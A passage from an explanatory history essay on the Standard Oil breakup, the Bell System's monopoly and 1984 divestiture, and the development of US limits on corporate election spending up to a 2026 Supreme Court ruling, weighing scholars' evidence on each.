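The law surely encouraged some companies to merge instead of forming a cartel, but it was probably not the main cause of the mergers. It applied equally to every industry, while the mergers were concentrated in some. They also peaked around 1899, four years after *Knight*. In her 1985 book on the merger movement, Lamoreaux found that the typical merging industry had built many expensive plants shortly before the depression of 1893. These plants cost nearly as much idle as running, so each owner cut prices to keep his own busy. The companies first tried cartels, but members cheated. Rockefeller had called such agreements "ropes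 of sand" twenty years earlier, before any antitrust law existed. British companies also merged in large numbers around 1900, although cartels were not a crime in Britain.

Most of the new combinations lost market share because new companies entered whenever the combinations raised prices. Lamoreaux cites a 1935 study of 136 large mergers that classed 37 percent as complete failures and only 44 percent as successes. Standard Oil, which controlled pipelines its rivals needed, was in a much stronger position.

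### Northern Securities and the Bureau of Corporations

In November 1901 J. P. Morgan and the railroad men James J. Hill and E. H. Harriman put two competing railroads, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, under a New Jersey holding company called Northern Securities. Both lines ran from Minnesota to the Pacific. Roosevelt's attorney general sued four months later, and in March 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the company had to give up control of the railroads. Harlan, now writing for the winning side, held that a state charter could not authorize what federal law prohibited.

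This threatened Standard Oil, because it had used the same kind of charter since 1899. It could still argue that Northern Securities owned railroads, which were plainly engaged in commerce, while Standard was mainly a manufacturer. That argument weakened in 1905, when the Court ruled in a case against the Chicago meatpackers that an agreement to control sales within one state could directly affect trade among the states.

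Roosevelt wanted to distinguish good trusts from bad ones, not break up every large company. In 1903 Congress created a Bureau of Corporations to investigate them. The bureau could collect and publish evidence but could not punish anyone. Roosevelt overcame opposition to it in Congress partly by revealing that Standard Oil executives had sent telegrams opposing the bill.

The bureau's first big investigation went badly. In 1905 it reported that the meatpackers' prices and profits were reasonable, without examining complaints that the packers bullied railroads and small dealers. A court then ruled that prosecutors could not use the information the packers had given the bureau, which wrecked a criminal case against them.

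The bureau's report on oil transport, published in May 1906, was far more damaging to its subject. It described how railroads still favoured Standard almost twenty years after the ban on rebates, for instance by charging it low rates that they had never filed with the Interstate Commerce Commission, so rivals did not know to ask for them. Lamoreaux credits the bureau's findings with spurring Congress to pass the Hepburn Act that June, although the House had already approved the bill in February. The government's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that the railroads cancelled practically all the secret rates when the government exposed them.

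### Texas's fine and Judge Landis's fine

Some states still pursued Standard Oil. Bruce Bringhurst, a historian of the Standard Oil cases, counted 33 state complaints against the company between 1880 and 1911, as the Cato Institute essay reports. Texas brought the most effective ones, against the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, which sold most of the state's kerosene. Texas cancelled Waters-Pierce's permit to do business, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. Waters-Pierce reorganized in Missouri, its president swore that it had no connection with any trust, and Texas let it back in. In 1906 witnesses in a Missouri case revealed that Standard still secretly owned more than two thirds of Waters-Pierce's shares. Texas sued again, won a penalty of $1.6 million and expelled the company. The Supreme Court upheld this judgment in 1909, and Waters-Pierce paid.

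A much larger federal fine was never paid. Prosecutors charged Standard Oil of Indiana with shipping oil to East St. Louis for 6 cents per 100 pounds when the published rate was 18 cents. The Elkins Act allowed a fine of up to $20,000 for each offence. In August 1907 Judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis counted each of 1,462 carloads as a separate offence and imposed the maximum for each, $29.24 million in total. The company's stock had a face value of only $1 million.

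An appeals court reversed the judgment in July 1908. It held that Landis had wrongly stopped the company from trying to show that it did not know the lawful rate, had miscounted the offences, and had based the fine on the wealth of the parent company, which was not on trial. At a second trial in 1909, the judge directed the jury to acquit.

### The federal suit and the rule of reason

The government filed its main case in St. Louis on 15 November 1906 against the New Jersey holding company, 70 of its companies and its most important officials, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. Frank Kellogg, the government's lawyer, told the Supreme Court that the holding company directly controlled 65 corporations, which controlled another 49 (*Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*). He spent much of his argument on the rebates of the 1870s, and when one justice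 asked whether they had even been illegal at the time, he insisted that they had. Kellogg challenged the exchange of shares that created the holding company in 1899. He said of Rockefeller's purchase of the Cleveland refineries, "The tide has carried that out to sea," and did not ask the Court to undo it.

Four federal judges in St. Louis ruled for the government in November 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld their ruling on 15 May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White held that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, a principle lawyers call the rule of reason. Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, since a shop that agrees to buy from one supplier is no longer free to buy from another. As Lamoreaux reads the opinion, agreements to fix prices remained illegal in themselves, but a merged company was not illegal merely because it was large. Its size raised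 a suspicion that it meant to monopolize, which prosecutors had to prove by showing that it had grown by shutting others out rather than by "normal methods of industrial development". White thought the evidence against Standard left no room for serious doubt.

UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) names Harlan as the only dissenter, while the Cato essay calls the ruling unanimous. Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law and had to dissolve, but he objected that the Court had added the word "unreasonable" to an act in which Congress had written "every".

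The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others* reproduces the decree, which barred the holding company from voting its subsidiaries' shares or collecting their dividends, but let it distribute the shares to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings. The lower court had allowed thirty days for this and had banned the companies from interstate trade until they finished. The Supreme Court extended the time to six months and lifted the ban, because the public might suffer if so much of the country's oil stopped moving.

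The holding company gave up 33 major subsidiaries, according to EBSCO, leaving 34 separate companies. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the old company, now owned about a quarter of nearly every one of them.

### Had the market already done the work?

The economist Robert Crandall argues in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) that the decree came too late to matter. He writes that the oil fields of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Louisiana and California produced 7 percent of American crude in 1899 and nearly two thirds by 1909. The Gulf fields were close to the sea, and the new fields were large enough for competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company to build their own pipelines, so Standard could not control the crude as it had in Pennsylvania. Demand also moved away from kerosene, Standard's strongest product.

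| Standard's share (percent) | 1899 | About 1911 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining, whole country | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Refining, East | 87 | 80 | 78 |
| Kerosene sales | 85 | 75 | – |
| Gasoline sales | 85 | 66 | – |
| Fuel oil sales | 85 | 31 | – |

The national refining share shrank by about 2 percent a year before the decree and 2.7 percent a year after it, so Crandall sees one continuous trend. The earlier figures measure refining capacity and the 1920 figure measures crude processed, so the small difference between the two rates may mean little. Crandall also compared crude oil prices and output before and after 1911, allowing for changes such as economic growth and new oil fields. He found no significant effect on prices and, if anything, slightly lower output.

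These numbers show that Standard was losing its national monopoly without government action. They are weaker evidence of what the breakup did. The 50 percent share for 1920 combines companies that by then had separate managers, so it cannot show whether those companies competed. In the East, where Standard had started, its share had hardly fallen by 1911, so buyers there had gained much less from the new fields. Crandall's price comparison also stops in 1917, during a world war and only six years after the decree, and it uses crude oil prices because he lacked yearly prices for gasoline and kerosene. He discloses that he had consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting its own breakup order.

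Market forces were not the only reason Standard was weak in the new fields. The historian Joseph Pratt argued in 1980 that Texas's antitrust law kept the company from expanding on the Gulf coast. Crandall replies that this cannot explain its losses in other states. Standard controlled only about 10 percent of the crude on the Gulf coast, compared with 10 to 45 percent in Kansas and Oklahoma. That gap is consistent with Pratt's argument, but the Gulf's access to cheap shipping by sea could also explain it.

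### What the shareholders gained

Investors did not react as if the government had destroyed a monopoly. Crandall compared Standard's monthly share returns with those predicted from the general market's returns. By this measure, the shares lost 10.9 percent when the government sued in 1906 but recovered almost half of that within six months. After the Supreme Court's decision, they lost about 4 percent by August 1911. *Titan Agonistes* (2004), a study of the same events, found no statistically significant effect on the company's shareholders.

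Rockefeller's fortune then grew from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was praying for another dissolution. *Titan Agonistes* tested several possible explanations for the gain, such as rising demand for gasoline and the old company's previously unpublished accounts, and found that none of them held up.

The simplest reading is that shareholders expected little competition, and at first they were right. The same people owned all the companies. Crandall counts ten refiners among them, mostly far apart, and each kept its existing territory. Some could hardly operate alone, such as Standard of Kansas, which had a refinery but no pipelines or sales network. Drivers saw no quick benefit either, since gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913.

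### When did the parts begin to compete?

The breakup soon helped bring a new refining process into use. William Burton, a chemist at Standard of Indiana, had developed a way to break heavy oil into lighter products under heat and pressure, which more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel. Executives at the New York headquarters thought building the equipment at full scale was foolhardy. The Indiana company built it once it was independent, and other refiners later copied or licensed the process. Shughart tells this story in his Cato essay as a lesson about timid large organizations, but it is also good evidence for the decree, which he opposes. Crandall himself credits better refining technology with eventually narrowing the gap between gasoline and kerosene prices. Somebody would probably have developed the process without the breakup, though perhaps some years later.

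Competition for customers took much longer to develop. It grew as the companies expanded beyond their original territories, according to *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967). The companies also came to have fewer owners in common as shares changed hands.

Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, assess the breakup by comparing oil refining with steel from 1899 to 1939. The government sued U.S. Steel, formed by a huge merger in 1901, in the same year it won against Standard Oil, but in 1920 the Supreme Court let the merger stand. At first the two industries performed much alike. By the 1930s competition had become intense in oil, while U.S. Steel kept prices high enough to shelter its rivals and slowly lost market share to them. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the breakup did little harm in the short run and was clearly beneficial in the long run.

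Two industries make a small sample, and oil had advantages that steel lacked, including new fields and millions of new motorists. Lamoreaux (2020) points out in *The Issue of Bigness in Antitrust Enforcement* that U.S. Steel had also bought or leased much of the country's best iron ore, which made it hard for newcomers to enter. So the comparison probably credits the decree with too much. But Crandall's evidence conflicts with the comparison less than his conclusion does, because he looks at the first few years and the benefit in the comparison appears two decades later. New oil fields ended Standard's national monopoly. The decree then allowed Standard's parts to become rivals and barred them from recombining to restrain trade. This was a real gain, but it came roughly sixty years after Rockefeller bought out Cleveland's refiners.

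### The laws of 1914

Most people welcomed the breakup, but many distrusted the rule of reason because it let judges decide which monopolies were acceptable. Businesses complained that they could not tell what was legal. In 1912 a jury acquitted the leading meatpackers, who had for years used a jointly owned company to steady their prices. The acquittal added to the sense that the Sherman Act was not enough.

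Congress responded with two laws in 1914. The Clayton Act restricted specific practices, several of which Standard Oil had used. A company could not charge different buyers different prices, or make a buyer promise not to deal with its competitors, where this might substantially reduce competition. It also could not buy shares in another company where the effect "may be" to substantially reduce competition. The words "may be" allowed the government to challenge a purchase before it produced a monopoly. But the rule on acquisitions covered only shares, so a company could still buy a rival's factories directly until Congress closed this gap in 1950.

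The Federal Trade Commission Act banned "unfair methods of competition" and created a commission to decide what these were. The commission replaced the Bureau of Corporations and kept its power to investigate, and it could also order companies to stop using such methods. The courts threw out most of its early complaints, and by the late 1920s, in Lamoreaux's account, business interests had largely captured it. It recovered in the 1930s and began winning most of its cases.

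Lamoreaux concludes that companies could no longer buy up all their competitors as Standard had done. But large companies did not become easier to displace. Two thirds of the 100 largest in 1903 had gone out of business or shrunk within about two decades, whereas more than 90 percent of the 100 largest in 1919 still had at least the same real assets half a century later. Large companies protected themselves by advertising, running research laboratories, collecting patents, and buying their suppliers and distributors, and the new laws allowed most of this.

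## How did the Bell System keep its monopoly until 1984?

From 1907 onwards, AT&T, which ran the Bell System, asked the government to supervise it, something Standard Oil never did. AT&T accepted public control of its prices, and regulators then helped to keep competitors out. Like other large companies, it also relied on patents, a research laboratory and its own equipment factory. It remained dominant for about seventy years after the government first sued it under the antitrust laws.

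### The independents

Alexander Graham Bell's two basic patents, of 1876 and 1877, each gave the Bell company 17 years of lawful monopoly. The company charged high rates and served mostly the business districts of large cities. Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* puts the stockholders' return in those years at almost 46 percent.

When the patents expired in 1893 and 1894, independent companies quickly entered the market, first in the small towns and farming areas that Bell had ignored, and then in Bell's own cities. The number of telephones in the country grew from about 270,000 at the start to about six million by 1907, of which Bell owned 3.1 million and the independents 3.0 million.

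Between 1894 and 1909, Bell's rates for business customers fell by nearly half both where it faced a competitor and where it did not. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, concluded that the company's own savings had lowered prices. Gabel replies that Bell had not performed comparably while its patents protected it. An independent could also have opened in any town that had only Bell, so the threat of competition may have kept rates down there too.

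Bell's main tactic was refusing to connect its lines to those of the independents, so a subscriber to an independent exchange could not call a Bell subscriber across the street. In 1902, 451 of the 1,002 larger towns and cities with telephone service had two or more companies, and a shop there had to rent two telephones if it wanted every customer to be able to call. According to American Heritage, Bell also withheld its long-distance lines to make independents sell their businesses. But in *Universal Service*, Mueller (1997) argues that the refusal to connect, which many independents also favoured, made the network spread faster because each side raced to sign up places the other had not reached.

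### Vail's case for regulation

The expansion strained Bell's finances, and by 1907 J. P. Morgan had gained control of AT&T. He brought back Vail, who had left the company twenty years earlier. Vail bought competitors instead of trying to outbuild them, and in 1909 AT&T acquired about 30 percent of Western Union, the main telegraph company.

He defended this with the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". Mueller shows that "universal service" then meant a single network on which every subscriber could call every other, not yet a telephone in every home. AT&T told its shareholders in a 1909 report that competition "compelled all to pay two subscriptions instead of one for complete service" (quoted in Purple Motes, *early U.S. telephone competition*, 2010).

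Vail accepted that a single company would need public supervision. *For Public Control*, a newspaper article of the time, reported his view that regulation had come to stay and ought to. In return, he wanted a government that chose to regulate to stop promoting competition. AT&T's report for 1910, quoted by Mises Wire, held that aggressive competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other".

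Vail's offer to accept regulation was shrewd as well as frank, because he probably could not have prevented it. States had begun to regulate telephone companies in 1904, and Bell had at first fought their laws. Kolko's claim that railroads wanted a federal regulator to protect them fits AT&T much better than it fits the railroads.

### Was the telephone a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a town has 1,000 telephone customers. A company must spend a fixed sum on poles, cables and an exchange, plus a further sum for each customer. If two companies divide the town equally, each pays the whole fixed sum but spreads it over only 500 customers.

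| Fixed cost | Extra cost per customer | Cost per customer, one company | Cost per customer, two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| $20,000 | $180 | $200 | $220 |

The amounts are invented, except for the $200, which is about what Bell had invested per telephone around 1900. Competition wastes a third of the money the town spends when the fixed cost is high, and 10 percent of the single company's cost when it is low. A monopolist could easily overcharge by more than that 10 percent.

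Gabel thinks the real waste was modest, though he admits nobody has measured it. The average switchboard in 1902 served only 225 lines, and at that size two exchanges cost about as much per line as one. The second telephone and its wiring made up less than a tenth of the investment. The independents' own association estimated that only 20 percent of territory overlapped in 1907.

*The telephone war* (Mueller, 1989) better explains why people accepted a monopoly. A customer of one of two separate 500-line exchanges can call 499 people, while a customer of a single 1,000-line exchange can call 999. Subscribers wanted the larger network even if it was no cheaper to run. But two companies could offer the same reach if the law made them connect their lines, so this argument supports interconnection at least as much as it supports a single owner.

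### The Kingsbury Commitment

In 1913 the Department of Justice sued AT&T over its takeovers on the Pacific coast. On 19 December AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised in a letter to the attorney general that AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes the second promise more narrowly, as applying only when the Interstate Commerce Commission objected to a purchase. President Woodrow Wilson was pleased that AT&T had volunteered to "adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*).

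The settlement let AT&T keep its local companies, its long-distance network and its factory, Western Electric. It did not require rival exchanges in the same city to connect with each other. AT&T could trade territory with an independent phone company, so that each had one city to itself instead of competing in two. An independent that connected to AT&T's long-distance lines had to use them wherever it could, which made it hard for anyone else to build a second national network. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, takes these gaps as proof that the commitment preserved competitors but not competition, and calls it "regulatory capture" by AT&T.

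Pai, a federal communications regulator who distrusted such bargains, judged the letter by what happened over the following century. At the time, the independents welcomed it as protection from buyouts. The ban on purchases also constrained AT&T somewhat, since the company needed help from Congress to escape it.

### Regulators keep competitors out

The Willis-Graham Act of June 1921 helped Bell by letting telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and by protecting approved mergers from antitrust law. Adam Thierer, a critic of the monopoly, found that the commission approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests to buy other companies between 1921 and 1934. The independent companies eventually kept only about 15 percent of the country's telephones, mostly in places where they did not compete with Bell.

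By then, most states had commissions that set local telephone rates. The commissions allowed a company to earn a fair return on its investment, and many required a newcomer to prove a public need before it could compete. The Communications Act of 1934 gave a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), control of interstate service. The act required reasonable rates but also made companies get the FCC's permission before building a new interstate line.

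Price controls restrained AT&T less than they seemed to, because its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned. Suppose Western Electric charged $120 for a switchboard worth $100, and a state commission allowed the local company a 7 percent annual return on what it paid. The local company could then collect a return of $8.40 a year from its customers instead of $7, and Western Electric kept the extra $20. Regulators examined these prices but had few independent purchases to compare them with.

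From the 1930s to the 1970s, regulators also kept home telephone service cheap by having long-distance callers pay more. Households and state officials therefore had reason to fear long-distance competition. Mueller writes that people only later came to see such subsidies as the monopoly's original purpose.

Regulation seems to have done more to preserve the monopoly than to create it. The independents' share started to fall when Vail began buying them, before most of the rules existed, and callers wanted a single network, which helped him. Without regulation, someone could have tried to build a rival network in the 1930s or 1940s, as thousands had done after 1894.

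### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

On 14 January 1949 the Department of Justice sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. The suit sought a structural remedy, one that changes who owns what. The Defense Department opposed the breakup because it relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, for radar and nuclear weapons work. With the Pentagon's support, AT&T got the case suspended in 1952, during the Korean War.

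After Dwight Eisenhower became president, his attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in June 1954, and the consent decree of 24 January 1956, a settlement made binding by the court, largely followed it. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone and stay out of any business except telecommunications. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

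The patent licences proved valuable, though not to the telephone equipment makers the suit was meant to help. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied inventions that built on Bell's patents. The figures here come from the 2017 working-paper version. A later patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so the study counted how often other companies cited 4,533 Bell patents. It compared each one with patents from the same year and technical field that had as many citations before 1949.

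Bell's patents and the comparison patents received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, once companies could expect the free licences, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 percent among large, old companies, presumably because small companies had found it harder to bargain with Bell for a licence.

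In telephone equipment there was no increase. A manufacturer could now use Bell's designs for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. The free patents were useful only to companies that could reach customers without going through Bell, such as makers of computers and other electronics.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, since patent examiners add some of them, but the close match before 1955 makes the result fairly convincing. The decree may not fully explain the spread of the transistor, one of the most important cases. Bell Labs invented it in 1947, and *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) finds that it spread much faster after AT&T began licensing it in 1952. That was four years before the decree, but AT&T was already under pressure from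 the lawsuit. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, later credited the suit with letting the American semiconductor industry get started.

### Hush-A-Phone, Carterfone and MCI

The Hush-A-Phone was a small cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so people nearby could not overhear. AT&T's rules banned it, and the FCC took AT&T's side. In November 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that a subscriber could use his telephone in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

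In 1968 the FCC applied that principle to the Carterfone, a Texas inventor's device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network, and decided that customers could attach any equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before attaching their own equipment. The FCC did not replace this rule with a system for registering safe equipment until the late 1970s.

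Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI) threatened a much larger business by proposing to carry calls between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, which needed a line of towers instead of hundreds of miles of wire. The FCC approved its application in August 1969, six years after MCI filed it, over objections from AT&T and Western Union. Microwave radio made a second long-distance route affordable, but MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers' telephones, and it complained that Bell would not provide the connections. When MCI began to offer ordinary long-distance calls, the FCC tried to stop it, but an appeals court overruled the agency in 1977.

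AT&T also lobbied Congress, arguing that newcomers would take the profitable routes and leave households to pay more. In 1976 well over a hundred members sponsored a bill that would have protected the company's long-distance monopoly, but it never passed.

### The breakup

In November 1974 the Department of Justice sued AT&T again. It accused the company of keeping rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers off its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department and others in Ronald Reagan's administration pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulation gave AT&T a motive to exclude rivals. If regulators limit what a company earns on local calls, the company can use its control of the local lines to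 earn more in markets that are less closely regulated.

That September, Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case and indicated that the government's evidence was strong. AT&T also wanted to enter the computer business, which the 1956 decree prevented. On 8 January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

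The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines, and could not make equipment or sell long-distance service. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act* attributes the long-distance ban to the fear that a company owning the only local lines could give its long-distance rivals worse connections, or charge local customers for its long-distance costs.

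Competing equipment makers benefited quickly from the breakup. Western Electric supplied 92 percent of the Bell companies' equipment purchases in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986, according to figures cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American patenting in fields where Bell had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields was about 19 percent higher than the comparison predicted (plausible range 7 to 31 percent), or roughly 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, but its output of important inventions did not. The overall increase may reflect companies patenting more without inventing more, though research spending in the industry also rose.

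The 1956 licences had produced no such gain in telecommunications, but other conditions, including the FCC's rules on equipment, had changed by the 1980s. Watzinger and Schnitzer also find that patenting in oil-related fields rose by about 15 percent after the Standard Oil breakup, further evidence that Crandall dismissed that decree too quickly.

The Bell System may have kept its monopoly partly because a monopolist has little reason to invent something that would hurt its existing business. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) reports that Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934 and that managers withheld it because they feared people would make fewer calls. It also notes that Finns could buy cell phones two years before Americans, but the FCC's slow decisions on radio frequencies partly caused that delay.

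The breakup left each regional company with a monopoly on local service in its own territory, as *United States v. Microsoft* notes. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to introduce competition by opening local markets and letting the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened theirs. The regional companies also began to merge. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought two of the other six, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. It bought a third regional company, BellSouth, in 2006. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, became Verizon in 2000 and later acquired MCI. The last of the seven, US West, is now part of the company once called CenturyLink.

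Two companies thus came to own six of the seven regional companies, their former parent company, and its most famous challenger. But they did not regain Bell's control over who could make a call, because cable and mobile networks also reached people's homes. By 2013, Pai reported, more than a third of American households used only mobile phones.

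## What became of the ban on corporate money in elections?

When AT&T lobbied Congress in 1976 to protect its long-distance monopoly, it could hire as many lobbyists as it liked, but it could not legally give company money to a congressman's re-election campaign. The Tillman Act had banned such gifts in 1907. The ban is still in force, but companies and the people who run them can now spend unlimited sums on elections in other ways.

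### Hanna's assessments and the insurance inquiry

Until the 1880s, American parties raised much of their money from government employees, who owed their jobs to the party and paid it part of their salaries. Congress restricted this in 1883, and the parties turned to business. Mark Hanna, the Ohio businessman who managed William McKinley's 1896 presidential campaign, asked companies for money in proportion to their size. He asked banks for a quarter of one percent of their capital, or $2,500 from a bank with $1 million. Standard Oil gave $250,000. The campaign reported raising about $3.5 million, several times what William Jennings Bryan had.

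Hanna thought of the payments as each company's share of the cost of keeping Bryan out of office. He did not sell particular favours, and by one account he returned $10,000 to a Wall Street firm that seemed to expect one in return. No federal law prohibited the payments. Four states, including Nebraska, where Bryan lived, banned corporate gifts to campaigns the following year.

Congress acted only after the New York insurance inquiry of 1905, which uncovered New York Life's gift to Theodore Roosevelt's campaign. George Perkins, a company vice-president, had paid the Republicans himself, and the company had reimbursed him with money that belonged to its policyholders, many of them Democrats. Prosecutors accused Perkins of larceny, but New York's highest court ruled that he had committed no crime because he had not meant to steal. Roosevelt, embarrassed by the gift, asked Congress in December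 1905 to forbid all corporate gifts to political committees.

### What the Tillman Act left open

The act took its name from Benjamin Tillman, a South Carolina senator and white supremacist who distrusted Northern corporations. It banned corporations from making "a money contribution" in an election for president or Congress. National banks and federally chartered corporations could not contribute to any election, even a local one. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $5,000, and an officer who approved the contribution could be imprisoned for up to a year.

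Executives could still give as much of their own money as they liked. In 1912 Perkins was one of the two main backers of Roosevelt's third-party presidential campaign. A company could also lend a candidate its staff or offices until 1925, when Congress extended the ban to anything of value. The ban did not cover lobbying or publicity outside campaigns, so the railroads could keep paying a Boston firm to supply newspapers with articles against regulation.

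Congress gave no agency the job of enforcing the act, and for three years it did not require campaigns to report their donors. Prosecutions were rare for decades. In 1973, during the Watergate investigations, American Airlines admitted giving $55,000 of company money to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign, and more than a dozen other companies turned out to have made illegal gifts. A court fined American $5,000, the maximum Congress had set in 1907.

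### From gifts to spending

Election law distinguishes contributions, which are gifts to a campaign, from expenditures, which supporters make themselves, such as when a company buys its own advertisements to help a candidate. The Tillman Act covered only contributions. Congress applied the same ban to labour unions during the Second World War, and the unions responded by spending money on elections directly. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which was mainly a law to restrain unions, therefore banned both contributions and expenditures by unions and corporations.

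In 1971 Congress confirmed that companies and unions could set up a separate political fund, called a political action committee (PAC). A company may pay its PAC's running costs and ask its executives and shareholders to donate, but the PAC can give candidates only what those people have donated. A 1974 law limited how much a person or PAC could give to a candidate. The number of corporate PACs grew from 89 that year to about 1,200 in 1980.

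The 1974 law also limited what people could spend independently of candidates, and in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court struck those limits down. It upheld the limits on contributions because a large gift can be a disguised bribe, but reasoned that an advertisement bought without consulting the candidate is worth less to him and is less likely to be payment for a favor. The Court also held that Congress could not limit spending to make the influence of rich and poor citizens more equal. *Buckley* left the ban on corporate spending in place.

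Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Court struck down, five to four, a Massachusetts law that kept companies from spending money on most referendums. The bank wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. The majority reasoned that the value of an argument to voters does not depend on whether a corporation makes it, and that a referendum has no candidate to corrupt. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that a state gives a company perpetual life and limited liability for economic reasons, and may reasonably fear what the company could do with those advantages in politics.

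In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), a majority accepted a version of Rehnquist's argument in the context of candidate elections. The Court held that Michigan could stop the Chamber from spending its general funds on an advertisement for a candidate, because wealth that companies build up with the help of corporate privileges has little to do with how many people support their politics. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court relied partly on *Austin* to uphold a new federal law that barred the use of company and union money for broadcast advertisements naming a federal candidate shortly before an election.

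### *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Businesses had paid for a small part of the film, and the 2002 law that *McConnell* had upheld prohibited the broadcast. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the group and overruled *Austin* and the relevant part of *McConnell*.

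Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the First Amendment does not let the government restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. He thought a PAC was no substitute because it is a separate body with burdensome rules. He also argued that *Austin*'s reasoning would let Congress silence newspapers, since corporations own most of them. He held that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, defining corruption narrowly as the exchange of money for official acts. A politician's gratitude towards a company, or the company's easier access to him, did not count.

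Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, replied that legislators can sell access and influence without selling their votes, and that they know who paid for the advertisements that helped them. He added that corporations cannot vote or hold office, and that their managers spend money that belongs to shareholders who may disagree. Stevens thought companies could say all they needed to through their PACs, and he pointed out that Congress had treated corporate money differently since 1907.

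Kennedy's argument about newspapers is strong. The 2002 law had to exempt media companies, and it is hard to say which companies those are. His view of corruption is weaker, because it is partly a claim about how politicians behave, and the Court turned it into a rule for every election in the country. In 2012 the Court applied that rule to Montana without a hearing. Montana had banned corporate election spending in 1912, after years in which the mine owners known as the Copper Kings dominated its politics (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*).

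Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt anyone, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. They struck down the $5,000 limit on such gifts. The ruling led to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

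Neither decision legalised corporate gifts to federal candidates. The rules for 2025 and 2026 were as follows.

| | The company | An executive, personally |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a federal candidate | Prohibited | Up to $3,500 per election |
| Gift to a national party committee's main account | Prohibited | Up to $44,300 a year |
| Gift to the company's own PAC | Running costs only | Up to $5,000 a year |
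| Gift to a super PAC | Unlimited, unless the company has federal contracts | Unlimited |
| Advertisements bought independently | Unlimited, unless the company has federal contracts | Unlimited |

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed another limit. It ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* that a party may spend as much as it likes in coordination with its own candidates. The vote was six to three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The Court had upheld limits on such spending in 2001, partly to curb donors' "undue influence" over officeholders. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official action or the appearance of it. Hanna avoided promising specific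 favours, so he was not corrupt in this sense.

The law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the limits on contributions from individuals and corporate PACs remain. But an executive who has given a candidate the full $3,500 can give the party more than ten times as much, and the party can now coordinate unlimited spending with that candidate. The executive may not direct the party to spend the contribution on the candidate.

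### Can a state take away the power to spend?

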